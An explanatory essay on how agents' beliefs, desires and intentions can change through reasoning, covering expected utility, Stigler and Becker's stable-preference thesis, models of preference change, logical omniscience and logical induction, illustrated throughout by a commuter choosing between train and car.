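# Agents that change their own beliefs, desires and intentions while reasoning, and how firmly attitudes are held

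## What are beliefs, desires and intentions, and how can reasoning change them?

Philosophers and social scientists commonly explain what people do by their beliefs, desires and intentions. A woman walks to the station because she believes a train leaves at eight, wants to be in the next town by half past nine, and has decided to go by train. Philosophers call these mental states attitudes, since each is an attitude towards some content, such as the train's leaving at eight. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. Decision theorists, who study choice formally, start from an agent's attitudes and work out which action those attitudes support.

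Attitudes can also change without new information. People talk themselves out of plans, notice that two of their opinions conflict, or realize on reflection that they no longer want something they have pursued for years. Orthodox decision theory mostly does not address such changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes it as a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. Other accounts treat reasoning as a series of changes to the agent's attitudes. In *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government*, the computer scientist Jon Doyle (1987) let an agent change any of its beliefs, desires or intentions as it reasons. He remarked that philosophers and economists would find this unconventional because they usually treat beliefs and preferences as fixed or slow to change.

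### The part each attitude plays in action

Suppose Mara has a meeting in the next town at half past nine. A printed timetable hangs in her kitchen. She believes that the timetable is current and that, if it is current, the 8:00 train runs. She concludes that the 8:00 train runs. She prefers the train to the car, and she intends to take the train.

To believe something is to take it to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief points out that this need not involve thinking about it. Mara may not have thought about the date of her timetable for weeks, but she still sets her alarm by the timetable. An agent's desires give it ends, and it uses its beliefs about the world to choose the means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains that a belief is true if the world is as the agent believes it to be, while a desire is satisfied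 if the world comes to be as the agent wants it. If no train leaves at eight, Mara's belief that one does is mistaken, but her wish for one is only unsatisfied.

On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. A disposition need not lead to action, so Mara can want coffee and still stay in bed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes rival theories that tie desire to pleasure, to what seems good, to attention or to learning. It also reports a difficult case from the philosopher Dennis Stampe. A nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and the thought itself disposes him to serve that way, though he plainly has no desire to double-fault. A full theory of desire has to account for this case, but building a model of reasoning doesn't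 require a full theory. Doyle stipulates what belief, desire and intention mean by the roles they play in making decisions and taking action.

A preference is a comparative desire, in which someone wants one thing more than another. Beliefs and intentions can also be comparative. Someone can think rain more likely than snow, or intend to fix the boiler before the roof. Comparative attitudes work a little differently from plain ones. Mara can satisfy her desire for coffee by getting some, but she satisfies her preference for trains over cars by choosing a train when both are available, and frustrates it by choosing a car.

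An intention is a commitment to do something or bring something about. Unless something interferes, Mara's intention will lead her to leave the house in the morning. Until then, she needs to work out details because of it, such as when to get up and where to buy a ticket. Computer scientists who build agents with beliefs, desires and intentions distinguish these attitudes in much the same way. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe beliefs as the agent's information, desires as its motivation, and intentions as the outcome of its deliberation.

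### Probability, utility and expected utility

Decision theorists replace plain beliefs and desires with numbers. A probability, between 0 and 1, measures how confident the agent is that something is so. A utility measures how much the agent prefers an outcome to the alternatives. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act leads to it:

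EU(a) = Σ Pₐ(o) × U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o, Pₐ(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does a, and U(o) is the utility of o. An agent that follows the theory picks the act with the highest total.

Suppose Mara is 0.9 confident that the 8:00 runs. If she goes to the station and it does not run, she misses her meeting.

| | The 8:00 runs (0.9) | The 8:00 does not run (0.1) | Expected utility |
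|---|---|---|---|
| Go for the train | 10 | 0 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 |
| Drive | 6 | 6 | 6 |

So she should go for the train. The answer would stay the same even if she lost a fair amount of confidence that it will run, because the train is the better choice as long as its probability of running is above 0.6.

The 10 and the 0 are arbitrary, like the fixed points on a thermometer, but once they are set, the 6 means that Mara would be indifferent between driving for certain and a gamble with a 0.6 chance of the good train journey and a 0.4 chance of missing her meeting. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring utility by gambles of this kind. The distances between utilities matter as well as their order. If driving were worth 9.5 to Mara, she would still rank the three outcomes as before, but she should now drive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's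 *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives a similar example about whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. With one set of utilities, taking it has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4. With another set that ranks the outcomes in the same order, taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4.

This calculation ranks acts using only probabilities and utilities, so Mara's intention plays no part in it. She could do the sum at ten in the evening, at six, and at the front door, each time without including the fact that she had already decided.

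### Why an intention is more than a strong desire

In *Two Faces of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1984) gives reasons to doubt that an intention is just the strongest desire. People often settle in advance on what they will do, and sometimes they settle on one of several options that attract them equally. Suppose an 8:10 train would suit Mara exactly as well as the 8:00. If an intention were just the strongest desire, she would have no intention to take either train, because neither desire is stronger. But she can just pick the 8:00, and once she has, she can tell a colleague when to meet her.

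Intentions also differ from desires in that they have to fit together into a plan that the agent could carry out if its beliefs are true. Someone can sensibly want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today while knowing that there is time for only one, but it would be irrational to intend both with that knowledge.

A person's strongest desire can also leave open what they will do. At ten in the evening, Mara may want to take the train more than the car and still be deciding between them. For the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), the key point is that even a predominant desire falls short of an intention because it need not involve a commitment to act.

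*The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu, 2013) argues that an intention is a desire paired with a belief, not a separate kind of attitude. Philosophers also disagree about whether intending to do something entails believing that one will do it. Paul Grice noticed that "I intend to do it, but I might not" sounds odd, which suggests that it does. Donald Davidson answered with the example of a man trying to make ten carbon copies as he writes, who may be making all ten intentionally without knowing that he is. Anyone who reduces intention to desire and belief still has to explain how the pair can settle a question and rule out conflicting plans. A model of changing attitudes needs to capture this role, whatever intentions consist of.

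### States and steps of reasoning

A state is the full set of attitudes that an agent holds at one moment. Doyle writes an agent's history as a sequence of states, … Sₜ₋₁, Sₜ, Sₜ₊₁ …, with one state for each time step. If we ignore everything else on Mara's mind, her history might begin with a state of three attitudes: the belief that the timetable is current, the belief that the 8:00 train runs if the timetable is current, and a preference for the train. She adds the belief that the 8:00 runs in the next state, and the intention to take it in the one after that.

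Both additions were steps of reasoning, which are moves from one state to the next that come from the agent's own thinking. Other changes come from outside. If Mara walks past the station and reads a notice saying that the railway has withdrawn the 8:00, she gains a belief by observation. Doyle also counts bodily influences as external, so a wave of tiredness that makes the car more appealing is not a step of reasoning. In ordinary life, the two kinds of change follow each other closely. Mara learns about one train from the notice, and then has to work out for herself that her timetable must be out of date.

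Mara's two premises imply that the 8:00 runs, but logic doesn't determine whether she should accept that conclusion or give up a premise. If she had good reason to think that no train runs at eight, giving up a premise would be sensible. The philosopher Gilbert Harman made the general point, which Doyle adopts, that inference, unlike implication, is an activity. A step of reasoning can therefore remove attitudes as well as add them. Logicians call reasoning nonmonotonic when new information or further thought can remove earlier conclusions.

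Any of Mara's attitudes could change in this way while she sits in her kitchen. The first example is a belief. She remembers that she pinned up the timetable in October and that the railway issues a new one every December. It is now January. She has known all this for weeks but never connected these facts. She stops believing that the timetable is current, and so loses her only reason to think the 8:00 train runs. If her confidence that it runs falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the expected utility of taking it falls from 9 to 5, and driving, at 6, becomes the better choice.

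Or suppose that Mara's beliefs about the timetable stay the same, but she asks herself what she likes about the train. She likes having an hour to read. Then she thinks back over her last few journeys, realises that she stood the whole way on every one, and now prefers the car. An economist might say that her real preferences haven't changed, because she always preferred reading in a seat to driving, and driving to standing, and has only corrected a belief about what the train offers. That is a fair reading of this case, but it fits less well if she finds, on reflection, that she no longer cares much about reading and now cares about being able to leave when she likes.

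Mara's intention can change while her belief that the train runs and her preference for it stay the same. She remembers that she also intends to drop off a parcel at a depot outside town that opens at eight. She cannot do that and catch the 8:00 train. The parcel matters, so she drops her intention to take the train and forms an intention to drive. She still believes that the train runs, and without the parcel she would still rather take it.

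Changes like these usually lead to others. In *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020) describe a household robot that intends to buy food and then cook it. If the robot learns that it can't afford the food, it should drop its intention to buy it. It then loses its reason to believe that it will be able to cook, and any plans based on that belief are also in doubt.

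### Why some changes come harder than others

Mara would find some of these changes harder to make than others. Suppose she gets to the station and the departure board lists no 8:00 train. She has to give up the belief that it runs, so she cannot keep both of the beliefs from which she inferred it. She will almost certainly decide that her timetable is old. She has relied for years on the belief that trains run when a current timetable lists them, and many of her other plans depend on it, so she would give it up only if she had to.

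An attitude's fixity is how hard it is to change. The fixity of a belief is usually called entrenchment, and an agent that cannot keep all its beliefs gives up the least entrenched first. An intention's fixity is called commitment, and the stronger it is, the more it takes to make the agent reconsider. The night before her trip, a slight inconvenience might make Mara drop her plan to take the train. Once she is on the platform with a ticket she cannot return, it would take much more. Her intention is the same but its fixity has grown, which is why Doyle speaks of attitudes that are easier or harder to change "at each instant".

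An attitude's fixity, or how hard it is to change, is different from its strength. A strong craving for coffee can pass in ten minutes, while a mild liking for window seats may last a lifetime. Different kinds of attitudes may also be fixed for different reasons. Most researchers take beliefs to be more or less responsive to evidence, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. A belief that stays the same despite contrary evidence therefore seems faulty. But evidence can't refute Mara's preference for trains, so if that preference is hard to change, there must be another explanation, perhaps habit or how much of her life she has arranged around it.

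An agent can fail by holding its intentions too loosely or too firmly, and van Zee and colleagues illustrate both failures with a robot. The first version abandons each errand as soon as somebody gives it another, so its owner never gets the beer he asked for. A later version keeps to a schedule but cannot rearrange it. It is told to clean the house at noon and is still cleaning at two, when it should be buying food, so there is no dinner at six.

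This raises two questions. First, why should a theory let attitudes change at every step of reasoning, when holding them fixed makes choice so much easier to analyse? Mara could decide by comparing 9 with 6 only because her probabilities and utilities stayed the same while she reasoned. Second, how can a model in which any attitude may change also represent one as harder to change than another, and could a single measure of that difficulty cover a belief about timetables, a taste for trains and a plan to catch the 8:00?

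## Why do economists and philosophers usually treat preferences and beliefs as stable?

The expected utility formula requires Mara's probabilities and utilities to stay the same only while she does the sum. Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, grants that preferences may change over time, but considers only the preferences an agent has at one instant. It is a further assumption that Mara will have the same preferences next year. Economists and philosophers have good reasons for making it, though some of those reasons support only a weaker version.

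### What the standard theory holds fixed

The standard theory comes mainly from two books, von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) and Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured utility using gambles with known chances, but Savage did not assume known chances. He began with the possible circumstances, which he called "states" (of the world, not of the agent), and the consequences that might follow. An act assigns a consequence to each circumstance. For example, going for the train gives Mara a pleasant journey if the 8:00 runs and a missed meeting if it doesn't.

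Savage assumed that the agent ranks all such acts, and he set conditions on the ranking. The first, in the numbering of *Notes Savage Foundations of Statistics*, is that the ranking is complete and transitive. Mara must be able to compare any two acts, and if she ranks the train at least as high as the car and the car at least as high as the bus, she must rank the train at least as high as the bus. The second is the sure-thing principle. Suppose heavy snow would close both the railway and the road, so Mara would miss her meeting whichever she chose. Her preference between train and car should then depend only on what happens if there is no heavy snow.

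The third condition already requires a kind of stability. If Mara prefers an hour of reading to an hour at the wheel, she must prefer it whether she supposes that it is raining or that it is dry. Learning about the weather can change which act she prefers, but not how she ranks the consequences, provided she has described them fully enough.

An agent that meets these and Savage's remaining conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. As Doyle notes, the agent's preferences also uniquely determine its probabilities.

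Stability means something different for beliefs, because the theory expects them to change. A Bayesian agent, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, starts with a prior probability for each claim. It also has a probability for each claim *given* any evidence it might receive. When evidence E arrives, the agent's new probability for a claim A is the one it already had for A given E:

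P_new(A) = P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) / P(E)

Suppose Mara checks an app and finds no 8:00 train. She thinks the app omits one in ten trains that run and never lists a train that doesn't run. Her prior probability that the 8:00 runs is 0.9. The probability of finding no listing was 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19, of which 0.09 comes from the case where the train runs. Her new probability that it runs is 0.09 / 0.19, or about 0.47. The expected utility of going for the train falls to 4.7, so she should drive.

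Mara's confidence has almost halved, but as a Bayesian she has been stable. The night before, she could have listed how confident she would be after each possible result, and her confidence now matches that list. Under the theory, she can't revise the list, and she can't change her confidence without new evidence. The theory can't account for her suddenly remembering that the railway issues a new timetable every December, because an ideal Bayesian has already drawn every conclusion from what it knows.

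Her preference between train and car has changed too. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, explain that the standard theory allows this because it separates two levels of preference. Fundamental preferences rank fully specified outcomes and never change. Derived preferences rank actions and change when the agent learns more about their likely outcomes.

| | Stays fixed | May change |
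|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The prior, and the probability of each claim given each possible piece of evidence | The current probability, when evidence arrives |
| Preferences | The ranking of fully specified outcomes | The ranking of acts, when the probabilities change |

### Why the assumption is useful

A theory of choice is hard to prove wrong if tastes can change at any moment. Suppose train fares rise by a third and Mara takes the train more often. An economist who holds her tastes fixed expects a higher price to mean fewer journeys, other things being equal, and so has to look for something else that changed. Perhaps parking became more expensive, which the economist can check. If the economist could simply say that Mara has grown fonder of trains, there would be nothing to check. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, called assumptions of unstable tastes "a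 convenient crutch" for an analysis that has bogged down.

Economists also need to assume some stability in preferences before they can call anyone's choices inconsistent. Suppose Mara can either drive or take the train, and she takes the train on Monday but drives on Thursday. Unless she is indifferent, this violates the weak axiom of revealed preference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, the axiom requires that someone who chooses one option over another in one set of alternatives should not reverse the choice in a different set. But because Mara made her choices three days apart, they are evidence of inconsistency only if she had the same preferences on both days.

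Welfare economists, who compare how well off people are under different policies, have a further reason to treat preferences as stable, since fixed preferences give them a single standard for the comparison. *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics* (2009) traces their dependence on tastes to their idea that an acceptable arrangement has to be a compromise between conflicting preferences. Suppose a town closes its railway, and within five years the residents have come to prefer driving. The closure made them worse off by their old preferences, but may have made them better off by their new ones. Assuming fixed preferences makes the comparison easier, but it isn't evidence that the residents' preferences stayed the same.

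Stable preferences also help people keep to their plans. Economists usually assume that people discount future goods at a constant rate, so a good worth v today is worth v / (1 + r)ᵗ if it arrives after t days. Someone who discounts this way and prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 50 days to two in 51, because the 50-day delay reduces both values by the same factor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, but prefers two apples in 51 days to one in 50. If the pattern persists, this person will plan to wait for the two apples but take the single one when day 50 comes, even without learning anything new about the apples.

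An agent may also have its own reasons to keep its preferences. In the online dialogue *'Theories of Values' and 'Theories of Agents'*, one participant argues that most changes to a person's preferences make the original preferences less likely to be satisfied. If Mara wants to spend her life reading, she has a reason to refuse a pill that would make her indifferent to books. The participant allows for exceptions, such as two people who each move towards the other's preferences to avoid a damaging conflict. But having a reason to resist a change doesn't ensure that it won't happen, since Mara might lose interest in books without taking the pill.

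### How Stigler and Becker explain a growing taste for music

The Latin title of Stigler and Becker's paper means that there is no disputing about tastes. Economists had usually taken this to mean that once an explanation came down to a difference in tastes, they should leave the rest to psychologists or anthropologists. Stigler and Becker took it to mean that tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, will still be there next year and are the same for everybody. They proposed to explain differences in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes. They did not think anyone could prove directly that tastes are stable and shared, and they asked that the assumption be judged by how much it explained.

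To make this work, Stigler and Becker had to widen the idea of a price. On their account, people use the goods they buy, along with their own time and skill, to produce the things they ultimately want, which Stigler and Becker call commodities. Nobody sells a commodity, but it has a shadow price, which is what it costs a person to produce one more unit of it.

Stigler and Becker used music as a test case. The economist Alfred Marshall had written that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become, which sounds like a change of taste. Stigler and Becker instead gave the listener a fixed utility function, U(M, Z), where M is the amount of music appreciation the listener produces and Z is everything else. Appreciation depends on the time spent listening and the listener's skill. Skill depends on education and past appreciation, so it grows with practice.

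Suppose, as a simplified example, that music appreciation equals hours times skill, and that each hour Mara spends on music costs her £20 in lost wages. As a beginner she has a skill of 1, so each unit of appreciation costs her £20. Ten years later her skill is 2, so a unit costs £10. Her utility function has not changed, but she now consumes more music appreciation, for the same reason that she would buy more apples if the price halved.

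The shadow price in the full model has a second term:

shadow price = w / MP − A

Here w is the wage, MP is the extra appreciation from another hour of listening, and A is the value of the time Mara will save later because today's appreciation adds to her skill. If A is £4 when she is a beginner, a unit of appreciation costs her £16, because part of her listening is an investment. In old age A falls towards zero, since she has fewer years left to use the skill.

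The model also predicts that time spent on music will grow with exposure only when demand responds strongly to the shadow price, which does not follow from Marshall's remark about growing tastes. Leaving A aside, suppose Mara spends 3 hours listening to consume 3 units of appreciation at the higher price. If she consumes 8 units when the price halves, her listening time rises to 4 hours. If she consumes only 5, it drops to 2½ hours, although she is enjoying more music than before.

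Some survey evidence fits the idea that practice builds musical skill, which makes difficult music easier to enjoy. *Demand*, a handbook chapter on the consumption of culture, reports an Italian study in which people who took part in musical activities listened to all kinds of music, while others mostly kept to popular music. But people with wide tastes may be more likely to take up an instrument, and the chapter cites a rival theory in which people learn about their own tastes by consuming culture.

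Stigler and Becker reversed the effect of experience for heroin. The commodity is "euphoria", and consuming it now makes it harder to produce later. Suppose a dose comes to yield half as much euphoria, and the user cuts back on euphoria by only a quarter. The number of doses then rises by half. On this account heroin is addictive because demand for euphoria responds weakly to its price, which reverses the causation most people would assume. Stigler and Becker inferred that taxing heroin would take money from addicts without reducing their use much.

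They also drew the less comfortable conclusion that if someone foresees all the effects of heroin and takes it anyway, preventing them would leave them worse off. This follows if heroin leaves its users' preferences unchanged, so anyone who thinks it changes them has good reason to doubt the conclusion.

Stigler and Becker used the same approach to explain why some people's habits are harder to change. When a country develops quickly, the young usually change their way of life more than the old. They argued that this can happen even if the young are no more flexible, because older people have spent decades acquiring knowledge and skills that suit the old environment and have fewer years left to benefit from new ones. Two people with the same preferences could therefore differ a great deal in how readily they change their behaviour.

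### What philosophers add

When a philosopher explains Mara's journeys by her preference for trains, that preference should also help explain why she bought a railcard, why she chose a house near the station and why talk of closing the line upsets her. If the preference appeared at each choice and disappeared afterwards, it would add little to the statement that she chose the train.

Philosophers disagree about what a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes behaviourists, who think preferences summarise patterns of choice, from mentalists, who think they are states of mind that can lead to choices. Functionalists identify a preference by its role, for instance in evaluating alternatives and motivating action. On all these views, preferences must persist for a while, because they are either patterns, which take time to appear, or lasting dispositions. But they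 need not be permanent. A rubber band's elasticity explains much of its behaviour for years, even though the rubber eventually perishes.

David Hume gave a different argument in the eighteenth century. He held that reason alone can never move anyone to act. Mara can work out by reasoning that the train is quicker, and her existing wish to arrive early may then lead her to take it, but reasoning can't give her a wish she doesn't have. In a passage that Dietrich and List quote, Hume says that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. He thought a desire can be unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief, and that even then the fault lies in the belief.

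If Hume is right, reasoning can change Mara's derived preferences by correcting her beliefs, but it can't produce or remove her basic ones. This claim is narrower than Stigler and Becker's, since things other than reasoning, such as hunger, age or grief, could still change her basic preferences. But Hume's view is the more serious obstacle for a theory in which agents revise their desires by thinking, because it would limit such revision to derived preferences.

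Some critics of Hume reply that certain desires are a kind of belief, and so can be criticised as beliefs can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two defences of Hume. One is that a desire the world doesn't match is unsatisfied, not mistaken. The other is that treating desires as beliefs conflicts with Bayesian decision theory. The second defence will do little to persuade someone who already thinks decision theory leaves out too much. Other critics appeal to desires about desires. An addict may prefer not to prefer smoking, and can criticise the craving on that ground without calling it false.

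### Does redescribing a change of taste explain it?

Mara came to prefer the car because she remembered standing on all her recent train journeys. A defender of stable preferences could say that she still ranked more fully described outcomes as she always had. Suppose she has always valued a train journey with a seat at 10, driving at 6, and a train journey standing up at 3. If p is the probability of getting a seat, and we ignore the risk that the train won't run, the train is worth 10p + 3(1 − p), which is more than the car when p is above about 0.43. Mara had assumed that p was 0.9, but she lowered her estimate to 0.2 when she remembered those journeys, so the train's value fell from 9.3 to 4.4, below the car's.

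This redescription explains something. It predicts that Mara will come back if the railway adds carriages and that she would pay to reserve a seat, and either prediction could fail. The only difficulty for a strict Bayesian is that Mara learned nothing new about her journeys and merely remembered them.

If she has instead stopped caring about reading, a defender of stable preferences could still say that she always wanted "a journey that suits her" and that driving now provides more of it, but this only relabels the change. The only evidence that the car suits her better is the switch it is meant to explain, and the defender could have said the same if she had switched to the bus or a bicycle.

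It would be different if Mara had recently discovered audiobooks. She could then enjoy a book while driving, and her ranking of journeys with and without books might not have changed. Without the audiobooks, she should return to the train. A redescription is useful when it identifies a changed circumstance that an observer could detect without looking at the choice itself. The rival explanation, that Mara has lost her taste for reading, has to meet the same standard, and it is more convincing if she has also stopped reading at home.

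Stigler and Becker anticipated the charge of relabelling, and answered it with an analysis of advertising. They argue that an advertisement makes people believe, rightly or wrongly, that they will get more of some commodity, such as prestige, from each unit of the product. This in effect lowers the commodity's shadow price, whereas on the usual view advertising changes what people want. Their analysis also allows a jewellery firm to have an incentive to advertise even if it competes with every other source of prestige, and this incentive may increase with competition. In the conventional analysis, a firm in a perfectly competitive market gains nothing by advertising.

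Their method can produce new predictions, but how far one should trust it depends on the commodity. Years of musical training are fairly easy to observe, but nobody has an independent measure of a heroin user's "euphoric capital". Economics had a similar problem with Jeremy Bentham's attempt to explain actions by the pleasure and pain they produced. As Doyle recounts, explaining everyday behaviour this way required some rather exotic pleasures and pains. Economists gave up the psychology but kept the mathematics of utility.

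Dietrich and List raise formal objections to explaining every change of preference as a response to new information. Such changes would have to obey Bayes's rule, so an agent could never come to want something because it became aware of a possibility it hadn't considered before. It also couldn't foresee that its preferences would shift without new information. Yet a man fighting alcoholism may refuse to enter a bar because he expects the sight of wine to reverse his preference against drinking, even though he already knows what wine is like. Dietrich and List add that learning rules out possibilities permanently, which makes it hard to explain people who switch back and forth. This last objection is weaker, since a Bayesian's probabilities can rise and fall repeatedly as long as they don't reach zero.

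A defender can avoid these problems by treating wine inside the bar and wine outside it as different outcomes, but then the agent must have beliefs and preferences about an enormous number of finely divided outcomes. Dietrich and List find this psychologically implausible. In their own proposal, the agent attends to different properties of the options at different times, but still has a stable way of weighing whichever properties it attends to. They concede that one could call this stable weighing a deeper preference over the options as the agent perceives them. The choice between the two descriptions hardly matters to a behaviourist if they predict the same behaviour, but to a mentalist it is a question about what goes on in the agent's mind, which Dietrich and List suggest psychologists may have to answer.

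### Evidence that preferences do change

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, after Stigler and Becker's paper, economists largely stopped discussing preference change. It also collects arguments for treating apparent changes in preference as real. Researchers have successfully explained behaviour by habit formation, parental influence and the imitation of other people. Appetites vary with blood sugar and hormones, and many patterns of behaviour change with age. These bodily changes are useful evidence because researchers can measure them separately from people's choices. Self-restraint also suggests that preferences change, since people who curb an appetite seem to be trying to alter what motivates them.

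Most people would also say that they remember wanting different things as children. But such memories are less decisive evidence of changing tastes than they seem, because discovering a taste can feel much the same as acquiring one. Someone who tries opera at forty and loves it may have acquired a new taste, or may have been wrong for twenty years about an old one. *Preference Discovery* cites extensive evidence that people make systematic errors in forecasting their own happiness. But it also cites a finding that people fail to predict *changes* in their tastes, which mistaken beliefs about a fixed taste would not explain.

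An experience that teaches a person something can also change their fundamental preferences. Dietrich and List (2009), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, imagine a capitalist businessman who survives a plane crash and decides to devote his life to charity. He has learned that planes crash, and perhaps that he might die sooner than he thought. If he had always wanted to do good before dying, that information could give him a reason to start now, and the change in his preferences would be derived. If he never had such a wish, the crash may have caused his new preference without giving him a reason for it, and the change would be fundamental.

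People may also form preferences where they had no ranking before. Bronk and Beckert argue in *The Instability of Preferences* that the constant creation of new preferences helps to explain the dynamics of capitalism. This challenges Savage's completeness requirement, which says that an agent must be able to rank any two options, because someone in 1950 could hardly have had a settled preference between two models of smartphone.

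Bradley (2008) sorts explanations by what they allow to vary in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*. Mara's switch from train to car could fit any of his three models, depending on what caused it.

| Model | What may change | What stays fixed | A possible reason for Mara's switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical conditioning | Information | Fundamental beliefs and desires | She reads that the January trains are full |
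| Jeffrey conditioning | Information and prior beliefs | Fundamental desires | She comes to think railways in general less reliable, though no single fact persuaded her |
| Generalised conditioning | Information, prior beliefs and fundamental desires | None of the three | She stops caring about reading |

The first model is the standard theory. In the second, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, every change of preference still comes from a change of belief. Only the third allows Mara's desires to change while her beliefs about trains stay the same. It takes this change as given and works out how her other attitudes should adjust. It doesn't explain whether thinking led her to stop caring about reading, or how.

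## Can beliefs change when an agent observes nothing new?

Mara observed nothing new when she realised that her timetable was old, but it seems sensible that she lost confidence in the 8:00 train. The standard theory cannot account for this change because the axioms of probability themselves rule it out.

### Logical omniscience

The axioms of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1. They also require that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). This is harmless when A is "it is raining hard" and B is "it is raining", but it causes problems in mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Whether the claim is true or false follows from the rules of arithmetic, so an agent must be at least as sure of the correct answer as it is of those rules. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit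 would sensibly give the claim a probability of about 0.1, but the axioms require an agent that is certain of arithmetic to give it 1 or 0.

Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience, meaning that the agent already knows everything that follows from what it knows. Such an agent learns nothing from a proof, because it was already certain of the theorem. Savage was unhappy with this and wanted a theory that took the cost of thinking into account. In 1967 he pointed out that his own theory would require someone betting on a remote digit of π to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

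Letting Mara say 0.1 conflicts with a well-known argument for the axioms. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent will accept but that together are certain to lose it money. Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti argued that an agent can rule out Dutch books only by obeying the axioms. Suppose Mara will buy or sell, for 10p, a ticket that pays £1 if the digit is a 7. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit can always take her money. If it is a 7, he buys a ticket from her and gains 90p. Otherwise he sells her one and gains 10p. But he wins only because he has done a calculation that she hasn't, which hardly shows that her price was unreasonable. The philosopher Ellery Eells made this objection in 1990, as Garrabrant and colleagues note.

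No computer is fast enough to make an agent logically omniscient. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) concludes that no program can calculate a logically omniscient probability function over the sentences of arithmetic. Such a function would have to give 1 to every provable sentence and 0 to every refutable one, and no program that returns an answer for every sentence can get all of those right. A computable function could ignore the logical relations between sentences, but then there would be little point in stating the agent's beliefs in a logical language.

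### Learning by thinking

In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), Ian Hacking made the rules of probability depend on what the agent knows. An agent has to give a logical truth probability 1 only once it knows that truth, and it has to keep P(A) ≤ P(B) only once it knows that A implies B. Until then, it may treat "A without B" as possible, even though logic rules it out. Working out the implication removes that possibility, much as an observation does.

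Let A be the claim that Mara remembers the facts about her timetable correctly, and B the claim that the timetable is out of date. Suppose she is 0.9 confident of A and 0.2 confident of B, and treats the two as independent. Then she notices that A implies B, so she has to rule out the case in which A is true and B is false. If she treats this discovery like a piece of evidence, she divides the probability of each remaining case by their total probability, 0.28.

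| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Memory correct, timetable out of date | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Memory correct, timetable current | 0.72 | 0 |
| Memory wrong, timetable out of date | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Memory wrong, timetable current | 0.08 | 0.29 |

Mara's confidence that the timetable is out of date rises from 0.2 to about 0.71. Her confidence in her memory falls from 0.9 to 0.64, because her memory now implies something she had thought unlikely. As Harman pointed out, logic allows her either to accept the conclusion or to doubt the premise, and with these numbers she partly does both.

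Hacking's rules specify what an agent should do once it has discovered an implication, but they constrain very little what it believes beforehand. Someone with no idea how to calculate the 87,653rd digit could be 0.99 confident that it is a 7 without breaking any of the rules.

The statistician I. J. Good had been working on the same problem since 1950. He described probabilities that change through calculation alone, calling them "evolving" and later "dynamic". Chess was one of his examples. A player who can see the board and knows the rules has all the evidence there is about whether a sacrifice will work. She may still give it an even chance, then look three moves further ahead and become almost certain that it will fail. Good's idea describes this change well, but it doesn't by itself determine which probability was reasonable before she looked ahead.

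### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues offer a test for such probabilities that treats them as prices in a market. On day n, an agent sets a price Pₙ(φ) for each sentence φ. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a confidence of 0.75.

A slow deductive process adds theorems to a growing list. By day n, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The process can represent mathematicians submitting checked proofs to a public database, or the agent's own slow attempts to prove things.

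Traders then buy and sell shares at the agent's prices. A trader is a computable strategy that takes the price history and produces a list of orders each day. An efficient trader must produce its orders for day n in polynomial time, so its computing time can grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

A trader's orders must also change smoothly as prices change. Otherwise, the market might be unable to settle on a price for a sentence such as "my price today is below 50 cents". The sentence is true at any price below 50 cents, so traders should buy it, and false at 50 cents or above, so they should sell. A trader that jumped from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents would trade at every price. If its orders change smoothly from buying to selling, there must be a price at which it does neither.

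A trader exploits the market if it can gain without limit while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks 50 cents a day until the proof appears on the list, so its total risk is limited. After that, it gains 50 cents a day forever. Garrabrant and colleagues value the trader's holdings each day in every way consistent with the theorems listed so far. A trader can therefore profit even from sentences that nobody ever proves. If it buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents, it spends $5. Once the list includes a proof that at least one is true, the shares are worth at least $10, even if nobody ever learns which.

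A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. This requirement is weaker than the one behind the Dutch book argument. The bookmaker who knows one digit of π can still take 10p or 90p from Mara. She fails the requirement only if an efficient trader could keep winning money from her without limit.

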